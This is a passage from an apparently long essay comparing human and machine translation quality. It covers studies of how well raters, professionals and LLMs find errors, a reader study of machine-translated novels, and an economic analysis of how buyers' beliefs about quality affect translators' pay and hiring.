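The assessors marked five times as many errors as WMT's raters, and almost as many major errors as the linguists, so a lack of translation training can't explain most of what WMT's raters missed. Popov and colleagues had tested the assessors' English and trained them in the rating method, and the assessors took over four times as long as WMT's raters, any of which could have helped.

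The counts don't show that the assessors and linguists found the same errors. The linguists also used a finer severity scale, so "major" may have meant something slightly different to each group.

### The gap on newer translations

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Yandex, compared the errors marked by 35 professional translators with those marked by 82 assessors who had advanced English but were not required to have translation training. Both groups received the same instruction in how to mark errors. The study used 600 English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 and 2025 rounds, most of them by LLMs such as Gemini 2.5, Claude and GPT-4.

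Three professionals marked each translation. The researchers used two of the three sets of marks as the answer key and scored everyone else, including the third professional, against it.

| Raters | Errors found | Serious errors found | Agreed on the better of two translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third professional | 47% | 65% | 75% |
| Assessors, two translations side by side | 39% | 56% | 68% |
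| Assessors, one translation at a time | 32% | 50% | 65% |
| WMT's original raters | 12% | 27% | 43% |

The inexperienced assessors missed more errors than the professional did, including more of the serious ones. They did better when they could compare two translations of the same passage, perhaps because differences between the two drew attention to possible mistakes. WMT's raters marked so few errors that many of their comparisons were probably ties, which would explain a figure below 50%.

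The assessors' weakness was overlooking errors. They were no more likely than the third professional to mark an error where the answer key had none. For someone deciding whether a translation is safe to use, missing a real error is worse than marking a false one.

The gap between assessors and professionals is smaller than the older experiments might suggest. Training may not account for all of it, since the professionals took a median of 14 minutes per segment and the assessors took 5. Professionals also wrote the answer key, so breaking a convention that only translators care about would count as an error. The researchers chose difficult passages where the translations differed, and they tested only one language pair.

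The study also doesn't settle whether inexperienced raters are more likely than professionals to prefer machine translation to human work, the question that began the dispute in 2018. Only 52 of the 600 translations were human, and Popov and colleagues didn't compare the two groups' preferences. The difference between groups of raters in WMT's 2025 results is only weak evidence that inexperienced raters are more likely to prefer machine translation.

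LLMs did better than the assessors at finding errors. A combination of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 60% of the errors in the answer key and 82% of the serious ones, more than the third professional. The researchers estimated that checking 10,000 segments would cost about $1,700 with the LLMs, $6,500 with an assessor and $49,000 with a professional. They had refined the system on the same 600 translations, which probably made its results look better. When choosing between two translations by their errors, the system picked the better one 69% of the time, slightly more often than the assessors but less often than the professional.

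### How far professionals agree

Even the third professional found fewer than half of the errors that the other two had marked. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), an Apple study from October, found similar disagreement in a much larger comparison of human annotators with each other and with four LLMs. It used WMT's data and Apple's own test of 70 language pairs.

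When two annotators marked errors in the WMT texts from 2023, the passages they marked overlapped with a score of 0.51, where 1 would mean that every marked passage matched. Agreement was better on major errors than on minor ones, and was only 0.10 on which segments had no errors. Segments were often several sentences long, and in a long one, one annotator would nearly always mark an error that another did not.

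Agreement on overall scores was usually below 0.667, the minimum researchers commonly require for tentative conclusions. In Apple's test, two rounds of annotation of translations from English into Hindi and Thai agreed no better than chance. Almaghout and colleagues suspect that one of the rounds was faulty.

The four LLMs generally did no better. People agreed with each other significantly more than with Gemini 2.5 Flash in 20 of the 44 combinations of language and text type, and significantly less in 8. The study used older or smaller models than the three that Yandex combined, which may partly explain why the results differ.

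Sometimes the human annotators were right to disagree with the LLMs. About 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the annotators consistently gave these zero. The LLMs gave them high scores, although their instructions also said to give zero for the wrong variety.

Professionals also differ in how strict they are. In the Chinese–English part of the 2021 Google study, the most lenient of six translators gave an average of 3.5 penalty points per segment and the strictest gave 6.3, although all six rated a similar mix of translations. A company that sends one translation to the lenient translator and a rival translation to the strict one could easily pick the worse translation.

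Agreement doesn't prove that raters are right. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examines the ratings that three experts and five crowd workers gave to 1,600 news summaries. The crowd workers agreed well with each other, with a correlation of about 0.62 between one worker and the rest, but their scores barely correlated with the experts' (0.01 to 0.07). The experts' scores depended partly on which program had written the summary, while the crowd workers' scores depended on which article was summarised and hardly at all on the program. These were summaries, not translations, but five bilingual colleagues could also agree about a translation for reasons unrelated to its quality.

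### When professionals see little difference

Professional translators don't always see much difference in quality between human and machine translation. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, Fischer and Läubli (2020) mixed the two within three documents from an insurance company and asked ten of its staff translators to correct them. They told the translators that all of the text was machine translation, so that the translators wouldn't spend time guessing which sentences were or judge those sentences more harshly.

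| Translation from German into | Human segments corrected | Machine segments corrected |
|---|---|---|
| English | 13% | 25% |
| French | 28% | 38% |
| Italian | 27% | 20% |

The machine's segments needed correcting significantly more often than the human ones in English and French. In Italian the human segments needed correcting slightly more often, though that could be chance. The translators also flagged wrong terms, omissions and typographical mistakes, but these did not differ significantly between machine and human segments in any language.

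Fischer and Läubli had trained the machine on text from the right field and given it the company's own terminology, advantages that Microsoft's news system lacked. They also told the translators not to correct style, which may have hidden a strength of the human version.

Mixing human and machine translations in the same document also caused problems. In the French document, the machine and the human translator used different terms for a sole proprietorship. After seeing the machine's term three times, a staff translator marked the human's term as inconsistent. The human's term was wrong according to the company's glossary, but in other cases this kind of mixing could make a correct term look like a mistake.

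### Subject specialists

Knowing the subject can matter as much as knowing how to translate. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, asked two groups to correct French machine translations of research abstracts about language technology. One group had 16 specialists in that field, and the other had four people drawn from translators, linguists, and the students and staff of a translation course.

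In the 24 abstracts that both groups corrected, the specialists left 68 of the machine's 353 errors untouched and the translation group left 131 of 358. The specialists' versions also had fewer terminology errors, 1.6 per text against 2.6.

The comparison favoured the specialists because the researchers had encouraged them to work on their own papers, so they already knew what the French was supposed to mean. The translation group was also too small and varied to represent experienced professionals, and one member's version of one abstract contained all the critical errors that remained after correction. Even so, Minder and colleagues found that the translation group stayed closer to the meaning of the English, while the specialists were more likely to leave something out.

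## What readers of translated books prefer

People who buy a translated novel usually read it themselves, whereas the pump distributor buys a manual for nurses to use. Few of these readers know the original language, and they are inexperienced at judging translations. But if they enjoy a machine translation as much as a human one, it is less clear that they have lost anything.

### Fifteen novels, each in two translations

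*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) describes the LAIT (Literary AI Translation) study, in which 15 keen readers compared published English translations of 15 novels with LLM translations of the same pages. Five of the novels were French, five Polish and five Japanese. The researchers chose recent translations so that the LLMs were unlikely to have learned from them. The readers, hired through the freelance platform Upwork, said they read 12 to 120 books a year.

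For the machine translations, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 analysed the original and wrote guidance on its style and recurring terms. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then translated the text in pieces. Both models reviewed each piece, revised the ones that fell short, and then checked the assembled draft. No human editor corrected the result.

Each reader had two books. For each book, they read the opening, about 8,000 words or 30 pages, in one translation and answered questions about it, then did the same with the other translation. One reader began with the human translation and another with the machine translation, and neither was told which was which. At least a day later, they reread the opening in passages of about 300 words, with the two translations side by side, highlighting good and poor wording and choosing the better version of each passage.

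| | Human translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred after reading the whole opening | 19 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Preferred in side-by-side passages | 522 of 772 | 250 of 772 |
| Reader keen to continue with this version | 66% | 54% |
| Words highlighted as good, per 1,000 | 108 | 69 |
| Words highlighted as poor, per 1,000 | 43 | 101 |

Readers preferred the human version both of whole openings and of passages shown side by side, but only the side-by-side preference was statistically significant. When they rated each translation separately, they gave the human ones significantly higher marks for smoothness and for being acceptable as a published book. The human translations also scored higher on immersion and on readers' willingness to continue, but those differences could be due to chance.

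Readers' preferences depended heavily on the book. They chose the machine's version of 4% of the passages in one novel and 88% in another, Asako Yuzuki's *Hooked*, where both readers favoured the machine translation. The original language had almost no effect on which version they chose.

All the automatic metrics that Ferstler and colleagues tried favoured the machine translations, so a publisher relying on those metrics would have reached the opposite conclusion from the readers. This kind of disagreement seems to be common with fiction. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) reports that a 2026 review by Maharianto found that metrics based on shared wording broadly agreed with experts or readers in only one of seven studies.

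### Normal reading and close reading

Readers preferred the human translation in 63% of 30 comparisons of whole openings and 68% of 772 comparisons of passages. The preference hardly grew, so the results give limited support to the idea that readers notice a loss of quality only when they look closely. The main difference is the number of judgements. Thirty are too few to establish a modest preference, but 772 are enough, even though many of them came from the same people.

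Close reading made readers agree more. The two readers of each book preferred the same translation of the whole opening in only 6 of 15 cases, no better than chance. They agreed on 64% of individual passages, and on 80% of those where both thought one version was significantly better. Readers often recognised the same bad passage but disagreed about how much it spoiled the book.

The machine translations were also more uneven. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the machine-translated passages and 12% of the human-translated ones. Someone following the story can get past a clumsy page and enjoy the next one.

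A machine translation of the opening of Wiesław Myśliwski's *Needle's Eye* had "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing". The human translator wrote "your legs won't do what they're told to" and then described eyes that can't make out the world. One reader understood the machine's sentence but found the human one much easier and more natural. A reader with only the machine's version might find it odd but couldn't tell whether the translation or Myśliwski was responsible.

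Most people who buy a translated book see only one translation of it. The smoothness ratings suggest that they would notice some of the roughness without reading closely, but without another version to compare, they may not realize that the book could have read better.

### Guessing which translation was human

After reading both versions of an opening, readers correctly identified the machine translation in 17 of 30 cases, when random guessing would give about 15. Of the 20 guesses that readers felt very or extremely confident about, 8 were wrong. Some readers relied on popular beliefs about AI writing, such as that it uses more dashes or avoids swearing. Seven readers based their guess partly on voice or emotional tone, and five of those seven mistook the human translation for the machine's.

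In 28 of the 30 comparisons, readers thought the translation they preferred was the human one, including all 11 in which they preferred the machine translation. Most had expected machine translation to be worse or easier to spot, so they may have assumed that the version they liked more was human.

Readers' beliefs about which translation was AI could also have influenced their preference. They chose their favourite before saying which of the two was more likely to be AI, but they had already guessed the origin of each translation after reading it, and suspecting AI might have put them off. Ferstler and colleagues never labelled the translations, so their experiment can't show how readers would react to the same pages with "translated by AI" on the cover.

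### Other languages and longer reading

The LAIT study is small, with two readers for each book, all recruited through one platform. It covers critically acclaimed fiction, so the results may not hold for cheap genre novels. The readers saw only the openings of the books, so they couldn't have noticed if a machine translation gave a character a different voice in chapter 20 or missed an echo of chapter 1.

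Tests of translation into English probably make LLMs look better than they would in other languages, because LLMs are exceptionally strong in English. In a small additional test, Ferstler and colleagues had a Japanese novel machine-translated into Spanish, French and Polish, and a Polish novel into Japanese. Five native speakers, most of them researchers or volunteers, preferred the human version of 103 out of 111 passages, and four of the five identified the machine translation. Where the Polish translator had written *nekrolog* (obituary), the machine had used a phrase meaning "posthumous press articles".

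Five readers are too few to settle the matter, but a 2025 study by Du and colleagues had a similar result. Zamaraeva and colleagues report that Du's team tested several ways of prompting ChatGPT to translate fiction creatively from English into Dutch, Chinese, Catalan and Spanish. In most of these languages, no prompting method came close to human translation.

### When experts prefer the machine

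Experts don't always prefer the human translation of a novel. In *Workflow matters* (2026), four experts compared published English translations of Chinese fiction with translations by two systems built on GPT-4o, an LLM from 2024. The 30 samples were short, averaging 166 Chinese characters. Two professors of translation scored accuracy, and two native English speakers who taught writing scored fluency. All four also chose a favourite for each sample, without knowing that any of the translations came from machines.

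The human translations received 29 of the 120 votes, and the two systems received 39 and 52. Random voting would have given each of the three versions about 40, so the human translations did worse than chance, but comparing their 29 votes with the systems' combined 91 exaggerates the gap. Although the three versions scored about equally for accuracy, the most popular one scored significantly higher than the human translations for fluency.

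Readers who can understand the original don't always prefer a human translation. The professors could compare the English with the Chinese, but they chose the human version only 13 times out of 60, slightly less often than the writing teachers did.

The most popular system rewrote its translation in a more literary style as a separate step. Its translations were about a third longer than the human ones and occasionally contained material that was not in the Chinese. Vivid writing may appeal more in a short extract than over 30 pages, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the LAIT readers also preferred the human version of short passages. The two experiments also differed in their languages, judges and books, and it isn't clear which of these mattered most.

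Polishing a translation can make it more fluent without making it more accurate, and readers can't judge accuracy from the translation alone. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), Tan, Zhu and colleagues had LLMs revise their own literary translations. When people compared the two versions, 98% preferred the revised one for fluency, but opinions on accuracy were much more mixed. When one of the models, DeepSeek-V3, polished translations without seeing the original, an automatic judge's score for fluency rose by 2.0 points while its score for accuracy fell by 3.8.

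### What publishers are doing

Ferstler and colleagues give several examples of publishers and booksellers already using AI translation. Veen Bosch & Keuning, the largest trade publisher in the Netherlands, announced in 2024 that it would use AI to help translate a limited number of books into English. That same year, the Japanese publisher Shogakukan released an app offering AI-assisted translations of light novels, a popular kind of short fiction, to readers in the United States and Canada. GlobeScribe markets AI translation to smaller publishers.

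In 2025 Amazon introduced Kindle Translate for self-published authors. Many of them could probably never have afforded a translator, so some of the resulting translations will take no work from anyone.

Harlequin France, a romance publisher owned by HarperCollins, is closer to replacing existing work. It is testing AI translations that people then correct, in partnership with the communications agency Fluent Planet, according to The Guardian's *‘Being Human Helps’* (2026). The LAIT results don't show how much readers would like these books. Human correction should improve them, but Harlequin may start from a less elaborate machine translation, and the target language is French.

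Human checks don't always catch machine translation errors. The academic publisher Springer Nature offers authors free machine translation followed by human checks. In 2024 it used DeepL to translate *'Capital' in the East*, a book about Marx, into German. In the chapter headings, "capital" was translated as *Hauptstadt*, meaning a capital city, instead of *Kapital*, a mistake any German reader could have spotted. The company told The Guardian that such errors are rare and that this one came from a limited pilot, which has since ended.

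### Losses that readers can't see

Readers cannot detect other losses without the original. In 2022 the French literary translator Yoann Gentric gave DeepL a sentence from a novel by Dana Spiotta, "Bright, sharp night air, bracing." It produced "L'air de la nuit, vif et vif, était vivifiant", which describes the air as "lively and lively". When Gentric tried again in 2026, DeepL offered "L'air nocturne était vif, pur et vivifiant", with three different adjectives. The second version reads well, but like the first it adds a verb, which Spiotta had deliberately left out. The repetition in the first version would have bothered a French reader, but nothing in the second would suggest that the original had no verb.

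Zamaraeva and colleagues found similar losses in subtitles for Soviet film comedies. In one scene, a tsar's banquet has piles of black and red caviar, but the rare delicacy is a cheap vegetable spread that Russians call "eggplant caviar". The researchers wanted the translation to avoid the word "caviar" for the spread, because English speakers might take it for a real kind of caviar and miss the joke without realising it. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used the word every time unless they were warned about this problem, in which case they always avoided it.

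There is still a good case for judging translated novels by whether readers enjoy them. People mostly buy novels for pleasure, and they have never been able to check human translations against the original either. If a romance reader enjoys a machine-translated book and wants the next one, it seems odd to say the translation has failed. However, the LAIT readers preferred the human translations overall, so this test doesn't clearly favour machines.

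But readers may also want the work of a particular author. Jörn Cambreleng, who directs Atlas, a French organisation that promotes literary translation, told The Guardian that machines produce generic sentences, while good translators look for words for something nobody has said before. Generic sentences can still be pleasant to read. One LAIT reader complained that machine translation "tends to flatten the author's voice", but that reader had a human translation to compare it with.

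Enjoyment is a reasonable test for readers who only want a good story, but it is not enough for those who want to know how Spiotta or Myśliwski writes, because a smooth translation can flatten an author's style without the reader noticing. Human translators can do this too, so this is mainly an argument for having someone who knows both languages compare the translation with the original before publication, and it doesn't show that a human must write the first draft.

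Authors can insist on a human translator even if they can't read the translation to judge its quality. Marieke Heimburger, who chairs VdÜ, the German association of literary translators, says authors increasingly require their publishers by contract not to use AI for translation.

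## How buyers' beliefs about quality set the price

An author who insists on a human translator but can't read the translation is acting on a belief about its quality. So is the pump distributor when it chooses between an agency and an LLM. The most the distributor will pay depends on how good it expects each translation to be, and that expectation may be wrong. Economists have studied markets like this since 1970, mostly those for used cars, insurance and jobs, and much of their reasoning also applies to translation.

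### Good and poor translators at one price

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains the problem using second-hand cars, some of which are defective ("lemons"). Owners learn whether their car is a lemon, but buyers can't tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them, and most of the cars left on sale are lemons.

Translators can be in the same position as the owners of good cars. Suppose half of all translators are good and half are poor, with these values per word (the figures in this example, and in the others below unless a source is named, are invented):

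| | Good translator | Poor translator |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the buyer | €0.12 | €0.06 |
| Cost to the translator | €0.10 | €0.04 |

The cost is the lowest rate a translator will accept for the job. If buyers could tell good work from poor work, good work would sell for €0.10 to €0.12 and poor work for €0.04 to €0.06, and buyers and translators would both gain from every sale.

A buyer who can't tell good translators from poor ones will get work worth €0.09 a word on average, so the buyer will offer at most that. Poor translators accept. Good translators would lose a cent on every word, so they leave for other work. Only poor translators remain, and once buyers realise this they offer no more than €0.06.

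Buyers now get what they pay for, but those who would have paid €0.11 for good work can no longer find any. If there was enough work for everyone, each word the good translators no longer translate is a loss of €0.02, which buyer and translator would have shared. Akerlof made the same point about dishonest trade, which causes losses by driving out honest business as well as by cheating customers.

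Good translators don't always leave. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of Akerlof's Nobel-winning work, gives the general rule that good sellers leave if their costs exceed the average value of what is on sale. In the example above, average work is worth €0.10 if two-thirds of translators are good. If more than two-thirds are good, the good ones can stay, although they earn no more than the poor ones.

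Akerlof showed, using cars as his example, that a market with many grades of quality can collapse completely. Suppose translators' costs are spread evenly from zero to €0.20 a word, and each translator's work is worth one and a half times its cost. If buyers offer €0.16, everyone with costs up to €0.16 accepts. Their average cost is €0.08, so their work is worth €0.12 on average, and buyers cut their offer to match. The best translators still in the market then leave, and the average value falls to €0.09. This continues until nobody trades, even though every translator's work was worth more than it cost.

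Nothing like this has happened to translation, so a realistic model has to be milder. Pym, Grin and colleagues (2012), in *The Status of the Translation Profession in the European Union*, built one for the European Commission in which translators work harder for higher pay. In their simulation, buyers first expect a quality of 0.85 out of 1 and pay 42 per unit of translation. At that price the average quality is only 0.76, so buyers lower their price to 40, and the market eventually settles at a price of 38 and a quality of 0.73. Good translators stay in the market and deliver a quality of 0.86. They would earn 44 if they could prove how good they are, so they lose about 14% of their pay because they can't. Pym and colleagues chose these numbers to show how the market might work, and did not measure them.

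### Adding a free machine

In Akerlof's model, buyers can't tell one seller from another. With machine translation, they know which product is the machine's but may misjudge its quality. Suppose a human translation is worth €0.15 a word to the buyer and costs the translator €0.10 a word to produce, while a machine translation is free. The buyer will pay a human only for the extra value, which is €0.15 minus what the buyer thinks the machine translation is worth.

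| Machine output is really worth | Buyer believes it is worth | Most the buyer will pay a human | Result for a 10,000-word manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.03 | €0.03 | €0.12 | Human hired, gain of €200 |
| €0.03 | €0.08 | €0.07 | Human not hired, loss of €200 |
| €0.08 | €0.08 | €0.07 | Human not hired, gain of €300 |
| €0.08 | €0.03 | €0.12 | Human hired, loss of €300 |

The last column compares the combined result for the buyer and the translator with what the opposite choice would have given them. The translator loses the job in both the second and third rows. In the second, the buyer overrates the machine and misses out on a human translation that was worth paying for. In the third, replacing the translator is efficient because the human version would add €0.07 of value at a cost of €0.10.

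The fourth row also describes a mistake, in which a buyer who distrusts machine translation too much pays a translator for work that isn't worth its cost. Translators have little reason to complain about this, so it probably gets less attention than the opposite mistake.

A translator can also lose income when buyers judge quality correctly. The buyer in the first row would have paid up to €0.15 a word without machine translation, and now pays at most €0.12. Falling rates are therefore not evidence that buyers have misjudged quality.

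A small misjudgement of risk can move a buyer from the first row to the second. Suppose either version of the pump manual is worth €1,500 if it contains no dangerous mistake, and a dangerous mistake would cost the distributor €10,000. For simplicity, suppose also that the human translator never makes one. If the machine actually has a 12% chance of making one, its version is worth €300, or €0.03 a word. A distributor that believes the chance is 7% will value it at €800, or €0.08 a word, and wrongly drop the human translator.

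Buyers who can't check a translation don't necessarily overrate machines. They could be too optimistic about some jobs and too pessimistic about others, and right on average. The experiments in which inexperienced raters overlooked errors suggest that buyers who judge by reading will tend to be too optimistic. But professionals have often rated the best machine translations as highly as routine human ones, so some buyers who still insist on human work may be in the fourth row.

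The two problems can also combine. *Status and technology in the professionalisation of translators* (Pym, Orrego-Carmona and Torres-Simón, 2016) describes fraudsters who steal translators' CVs and send clients raw machine output. Suppose a buyer thinks half the people offering human translation are frauds, and knows that machine output is worth €0.03. Hiring someone at random brings work worth €0.09 on average, but the buyer can get €0.03 of that value free from a machine and so will pay no more than €0.06. Genuine translators, who need €0.10, lose the work even though the buyer values machine output correctly.

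All these calculations cover only the buyer and the translator. If a wrong dose injures a patient and the distributor doesn't bear the full cost, dropping the translator could profit the distributor and still do more harm than good.

### Certificates, degrees and reputation

Good translators can try to show that they are good. Michael Spence, who shared the prize with Akerlof, worked out when buyers can believe such a signal. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, it must cost good sellers sufficiently less than bad ones. Suppose a certificate brings a translator €2,000 in extra income, and preparing for the exam costs a good translator €500 and a poor one €5,000. Only good translators will take the exam, so buyers can trust the certificate. If anyone can buy the certificate for €200, poor translators will buy it too, and buyers will learn nothing from it.

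In 2011 Pym and colleagues found a website selling the title of Certified Translation Professional for $227. The site offered the title in 22 language pairs but presented its training staff as experts in only five, and it was unclear whether, or how far, its online exam tested language skills. In every EU country except Slovakia, an unqualified person could start work as a translator, although many countries restricted who could translate official documents.

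Credentials that are harder to obtain may have some value. In a survey by the French translators' association, members charged about 9% more an hour than non-members with similar experience, education and languages. Buyers may be paying for the membership, but the association may also attract translators who already charge more. Pym and colleagues call these results exploratory. They also found that employers faced with many confusing credentials tended to trust experience or their own tests more than degrees or memberships.

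In *Perceived benefits of translator certification to stakeholders in the translation profession*, Chan (2010) surveyed the people who hire translators for translation companies. They thought certification would make recruitment easier and bring translators more job offers, but might barely raise their pay.

Useless signals can even harm good translators. In a second simulation by Pym and colleagues, translators have to raise their minimum rates to pay for credentials so common that buyers ignore them. Good translators need at least 40 per unit but were getting 38, so they leave the market and the price falls to 27. Translators with regular clients may escape this because those clients already know their work.

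The online marketplace ProZ.com, where translators bid for jobs, has used both good and bad signals of translators' quality. Pym and colleagues (2016) argue that bidding at first drove down prices and pushed trustworthy translators off the site, as in Akerlof's model. ProZ later added identity checks, client feedback, its own accreditation and points for answering other translators' questions about terminology. The points are a fairly good signal by Spence's test, because someone who doesn't know the languages will struggle to earn them. But the site also listed paying members above everyone else, and a poor translator can pay the fee as easily as a good one. The study relied mainly on archived web pages, which can't be used to judge the quality of the translators who left.

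Buyers who can't judge a translation may rely heavily on what they hear about the translator. De Wille and Bermúdez Bausela (2018), in *Quality Perceptions and Professional Status in Translation*, asked 48 translation students and lecturers in Spain to choose the best of three Spanish translations by a novice, a trained student and an expert. The least experienced students chose the expert's version 27% of the time when the translations were unlabelled and 57% when they were correctly labelled. When the labels were false, these students chose the version labelled as the expert's more often than the one the expert had written. Lecturers and more advanced students still chose the expert's actual version slightly more often.

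The least experienced group had only 11 students, and none of the participants was a real buyer. But all the participants could read both languages, and a buyer who can't would have even less besides the label to judge quality by.

Australia has perhaps the most developed certification system in the world, which makes it a useful test of how much certificates can do. In a government survey of more than 2,000 translators and interpreters there, nearly a third of those who answered a question about leaving the sector said they were likely to do so. Pym and others studied the Australian market and concluded that no certification system could counter all the pressures on it, which may include low pay, deceptive business practices and an oversupply of certificates.

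The figure of a third is too high. Macreadie and Pym, in *Why interpreters and translators say they are likely to leave the sector*, point out that some respondents were retiring and that 40% had skipped the question. They arrive at 16.3%, which is in the usual range for nurses and teachers. But their calculation in effect counts everyone who skipped the question as staying, so the true figure is probably between the two. The survey also didn't measure skill, so it can't test the prediction from Akerlof's argument that good translators are more likely to leave than poor ones.

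Buyers can also use a contract to sort good translators from poor ones. Suppose the distributor offers €0.12 a word, payable only if an independent linguist finds no serious mistakes. A good translator who expects to pass 95% of the time will earn €0.114 a word on average, enough to cover the €0.10 cost. A poor one who passes a quarter of the time will earn €0.03, less than the €0.04 cost, and will turn the job down. But the distributor gains only €0.006 a word from this arrangement, or €60 on the whole manual, so it can afford to pay the linguist to check a sample but not all 10,000 words.

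### Why buyers discount a translator's advice

A translator is best placed to tell the distributor that its manual needs human translation, but would also be paid for the work. An honest translator would recommend human translation for the manual, but so would a dishonest one, who would recommend it for everything. Neither loses money by giving this advice, so the distributor learns little from it and is right to be wary. Advice to use free machine translation for the parts list would be more convincing, because the translator loses money by giving it. The same caution should apply to companies that sell machine translation.

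*Beyond words* (Palmer, 2026), an article for the Institute of Translation and Interpreting, a British professional body, describes University of Surrey research on marketing translation. Agencies told the researchers that clients often mistook their expertise for self-interest and constantly had to be reassured that the agencies weren't against automation. When clients can't see what they would gain from a better service, they choose by price. Palmer also argues that free tools have made translation look like a simple mechanical task.

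The agencies may have encouraged this view. In an earlier part of the research, which Palmer described in the trade magazine MultiLingual in 2025, she analysed 452 web pages from 70 large agencies that specialised in marketing translation. The agencies often called ordinary human translation "slow", "costly" or "rigid". They mostly presented two more expensive services, localisation (adapting a text to another culture) and transcreation (rewriting advertising more freely), as going beyond translation.

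They presented post-editing, the cheaper service, as equal to translation in 47% of their descriptions of it and as something more in 27%. They used the word "quality" almost twice as often when describing post-editing as when describing human translation, usually with a promise that the result would be just as good. A client who believes this has no reason to pay extra for a human translation.

Palmer warns that translation could become a market for lemons, as post-editing pushes out work that translators tailor more closely to the client. The comparison with Akerlof is loose. Lemons drive out good cars because buyers can't tell them apart and pay the same for both, whereas agencies sell post-editing under its own name at a lower price. Clients know they are buying the cheaper service but may underestimate how much worse it is, which is closer to the example of the free machine. Whether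 they are mistaken depends on how much worse post-editing really is, and the Surrey research didn't measure that.

Another limitation is that nobody asked the clients what they believed. The later part of the research was a survey and interviews with senior agency managers, who may have their own reasons for saying that clients undervalue them. Palmer doesn't give the number of managers surveyed, and *Data for Service Diversification according to LSP managers* (2026), the archived dataset, lists only five interview files. Marketing copy also isn't typical of all translation, because its buyers can sometimes judge it by sales.

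### How buyers find out

In Akerlof's model, buyers never learn which seller is good. Translation buyers can often learn this, at least to some extent, so the model probably exaggerates the problem for many of them.

Buyers most commonly judge a translator's quality through repeat custom. A client who has used the same translator for ten years, with no complaints from the people who read the translations, has better evidence of quality than any certificate. The translator also has a reason to look up the term for a valve instead of guessing, because one bad job could lose them years of work. However, this depends on the client hearing about mistakes and on having enough jobs to judge by. If a machine has a 12% chance of making a dangerous mistake in each manual, there is a 53% chance that it will translate five manuals without one. If the risk is 7%, the chance is 70%. A distributor that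 has had five good manuals from an LLM therefore has little idea which risk it faces, even if it would have heard about every mistake.

Some buyers know a great deal about translation. *Seeking a Co-Pilot* (Karandysovsky, 2025), a report for ATC, describes a range from companies with whole departments for translation and localisation to ones where a salesperson abroad translates the sales pitch because nobody else thought of it. A company with its own bilingual staff can catch a misleading promise about post-editing. Unlike the pump distributor, the salesperson can at least read both texts.

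Agencies can also help solve the problem. Akerlof noted that merchants who can recognise good quality and guarantee it can profit from doing so. An agency whose reviser compares the English manual with the German is this kind of merchant. But the client then has to judge the agency instead of the translator, which is easier only if the agency has a reputation to lose.

Visible failures also change buyers' beliefs. Springer Nature's machine-translated book on Marx, which rendered "capital" as "capital city" in its chapter headings, has probably taught a few publishers to check machine translations. But buyers mostly hear about the mistakes that are easiest to spot. A run of ridiculous errors could make them too suspicious of machine translation in general. As those errors become rarer, buyers may relax, even if errors that are harder to spot, such as wrong medication doses, are still getting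 through.

Cheap machine translation also creates new demand. Suppose a company has old support pages that would be worth €0.05 a word in another language. It would not have paid a translator €0.10 a word for them, so if a free machine version is worth €0.03, the company gains and no translator loses anything. Karandysovsky found that buyers with well-developed translation programmes were using AI to revive previously unfeasible projects. Some of this could lead to paid human work later, for example if the support pages bring in foreign customers who need contracts translated.

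Nimdzi, a consultancy, estimates that the language services industry continued to grow in 2024, by 5.6% to $71.7 billion, though it has lowered its forecast from the 7% a year it expected before AI. The market has not collapsed, which Akerlof's model allows for, but the total covers the whole industry's revenue and could rise while the share that goes to translators falls.

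## How organisations test and buy translation

Buyers can test suppliers instead of relying on general beliefs about human and machine translation. They can ask suppliers to translate a sample, have somebody mark the results, weigh the marks against the prices, and check the work as it arrives. Each of these steps can favour the wrong supplier, even when the buyer is careful.

### The sample

Suppose the pump distributor tests an LLM before using it for manuals. It has the LLM translate 20 segments, about 2,000 words, and asks a bilingual employee to look for mistakes. If the LLM makes one serious mistake per 100 segments on average, the chance that all 20 segments contain none is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The trial will probably find no serious mistakes, even though the LLM would make about one in every 100-segment manual.

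If the employee notices only half of the serious errors, the chance of finding none rises to 90%. Half is a realistic assumption, because inexperienced assessors found 50% to 56% of the serious errors in the later English–Russian study by Popov and colleagues.

A sample of about 300 segments has a 95% chance of containing at least one serious mistake, but a checker may miss it. The table shows how many segments different checkers would need to read for a 95% chance of finding one, based on that study's detection rates and prices.

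| Checker | Serious errors found | Segments needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced assessor | 50% | 600 | $390 |
| Professional translator | 65% | 460 | $2,250 |
| Three LLMs combined | 82% | 360 | $60 |

The test may overstate the LLMs' value for money because the researchers had refined the system on the same texts they used to test it. About 29% of the passages it marked as serious errors didn't match a serious error in the professionals' answer key. False alarms would probably make up a larger share in a text with few mistakes, so someone who reads both languages would have to check the marked passages. A buyer could still save money by having LLMs mark suspicious passages and paying a professional to check only those.

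Sampling is better for choosing a supplier than for showing that a particular document is safe. To be 95% sure that the LLM makes fewer than one serious mistake per 1,000 segments, or one in ten manuals, the distributor would have to check about 3,000 segments and find none. That is 30 manuals, and checking them at the professional's price would cost about $15,000, even if the checker never missed anything. The same professional could read one whole manual for about $490.

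The kind of sample matters as well as its size. For the master's thesis *A Two-Track Evaluation of LLM and NMT Translation for Regulated Pension Communication*, Radunovic (2026) asked native speakers to judge translations of six excerpts from Dutch pension letters into seven languages. They preferred GPT-4 to Microsoft's Azure Translator in every language. Six excerpts can reveal such a consistent preference, but they are too few to measure rare mistakes reliably. If one excerpt in 100 contains a serious mistake, a sample of six will contain none 94% of the time. Radunovic warns that one mistranslated paragraph can make a whole letter unusable even if its average score is high.

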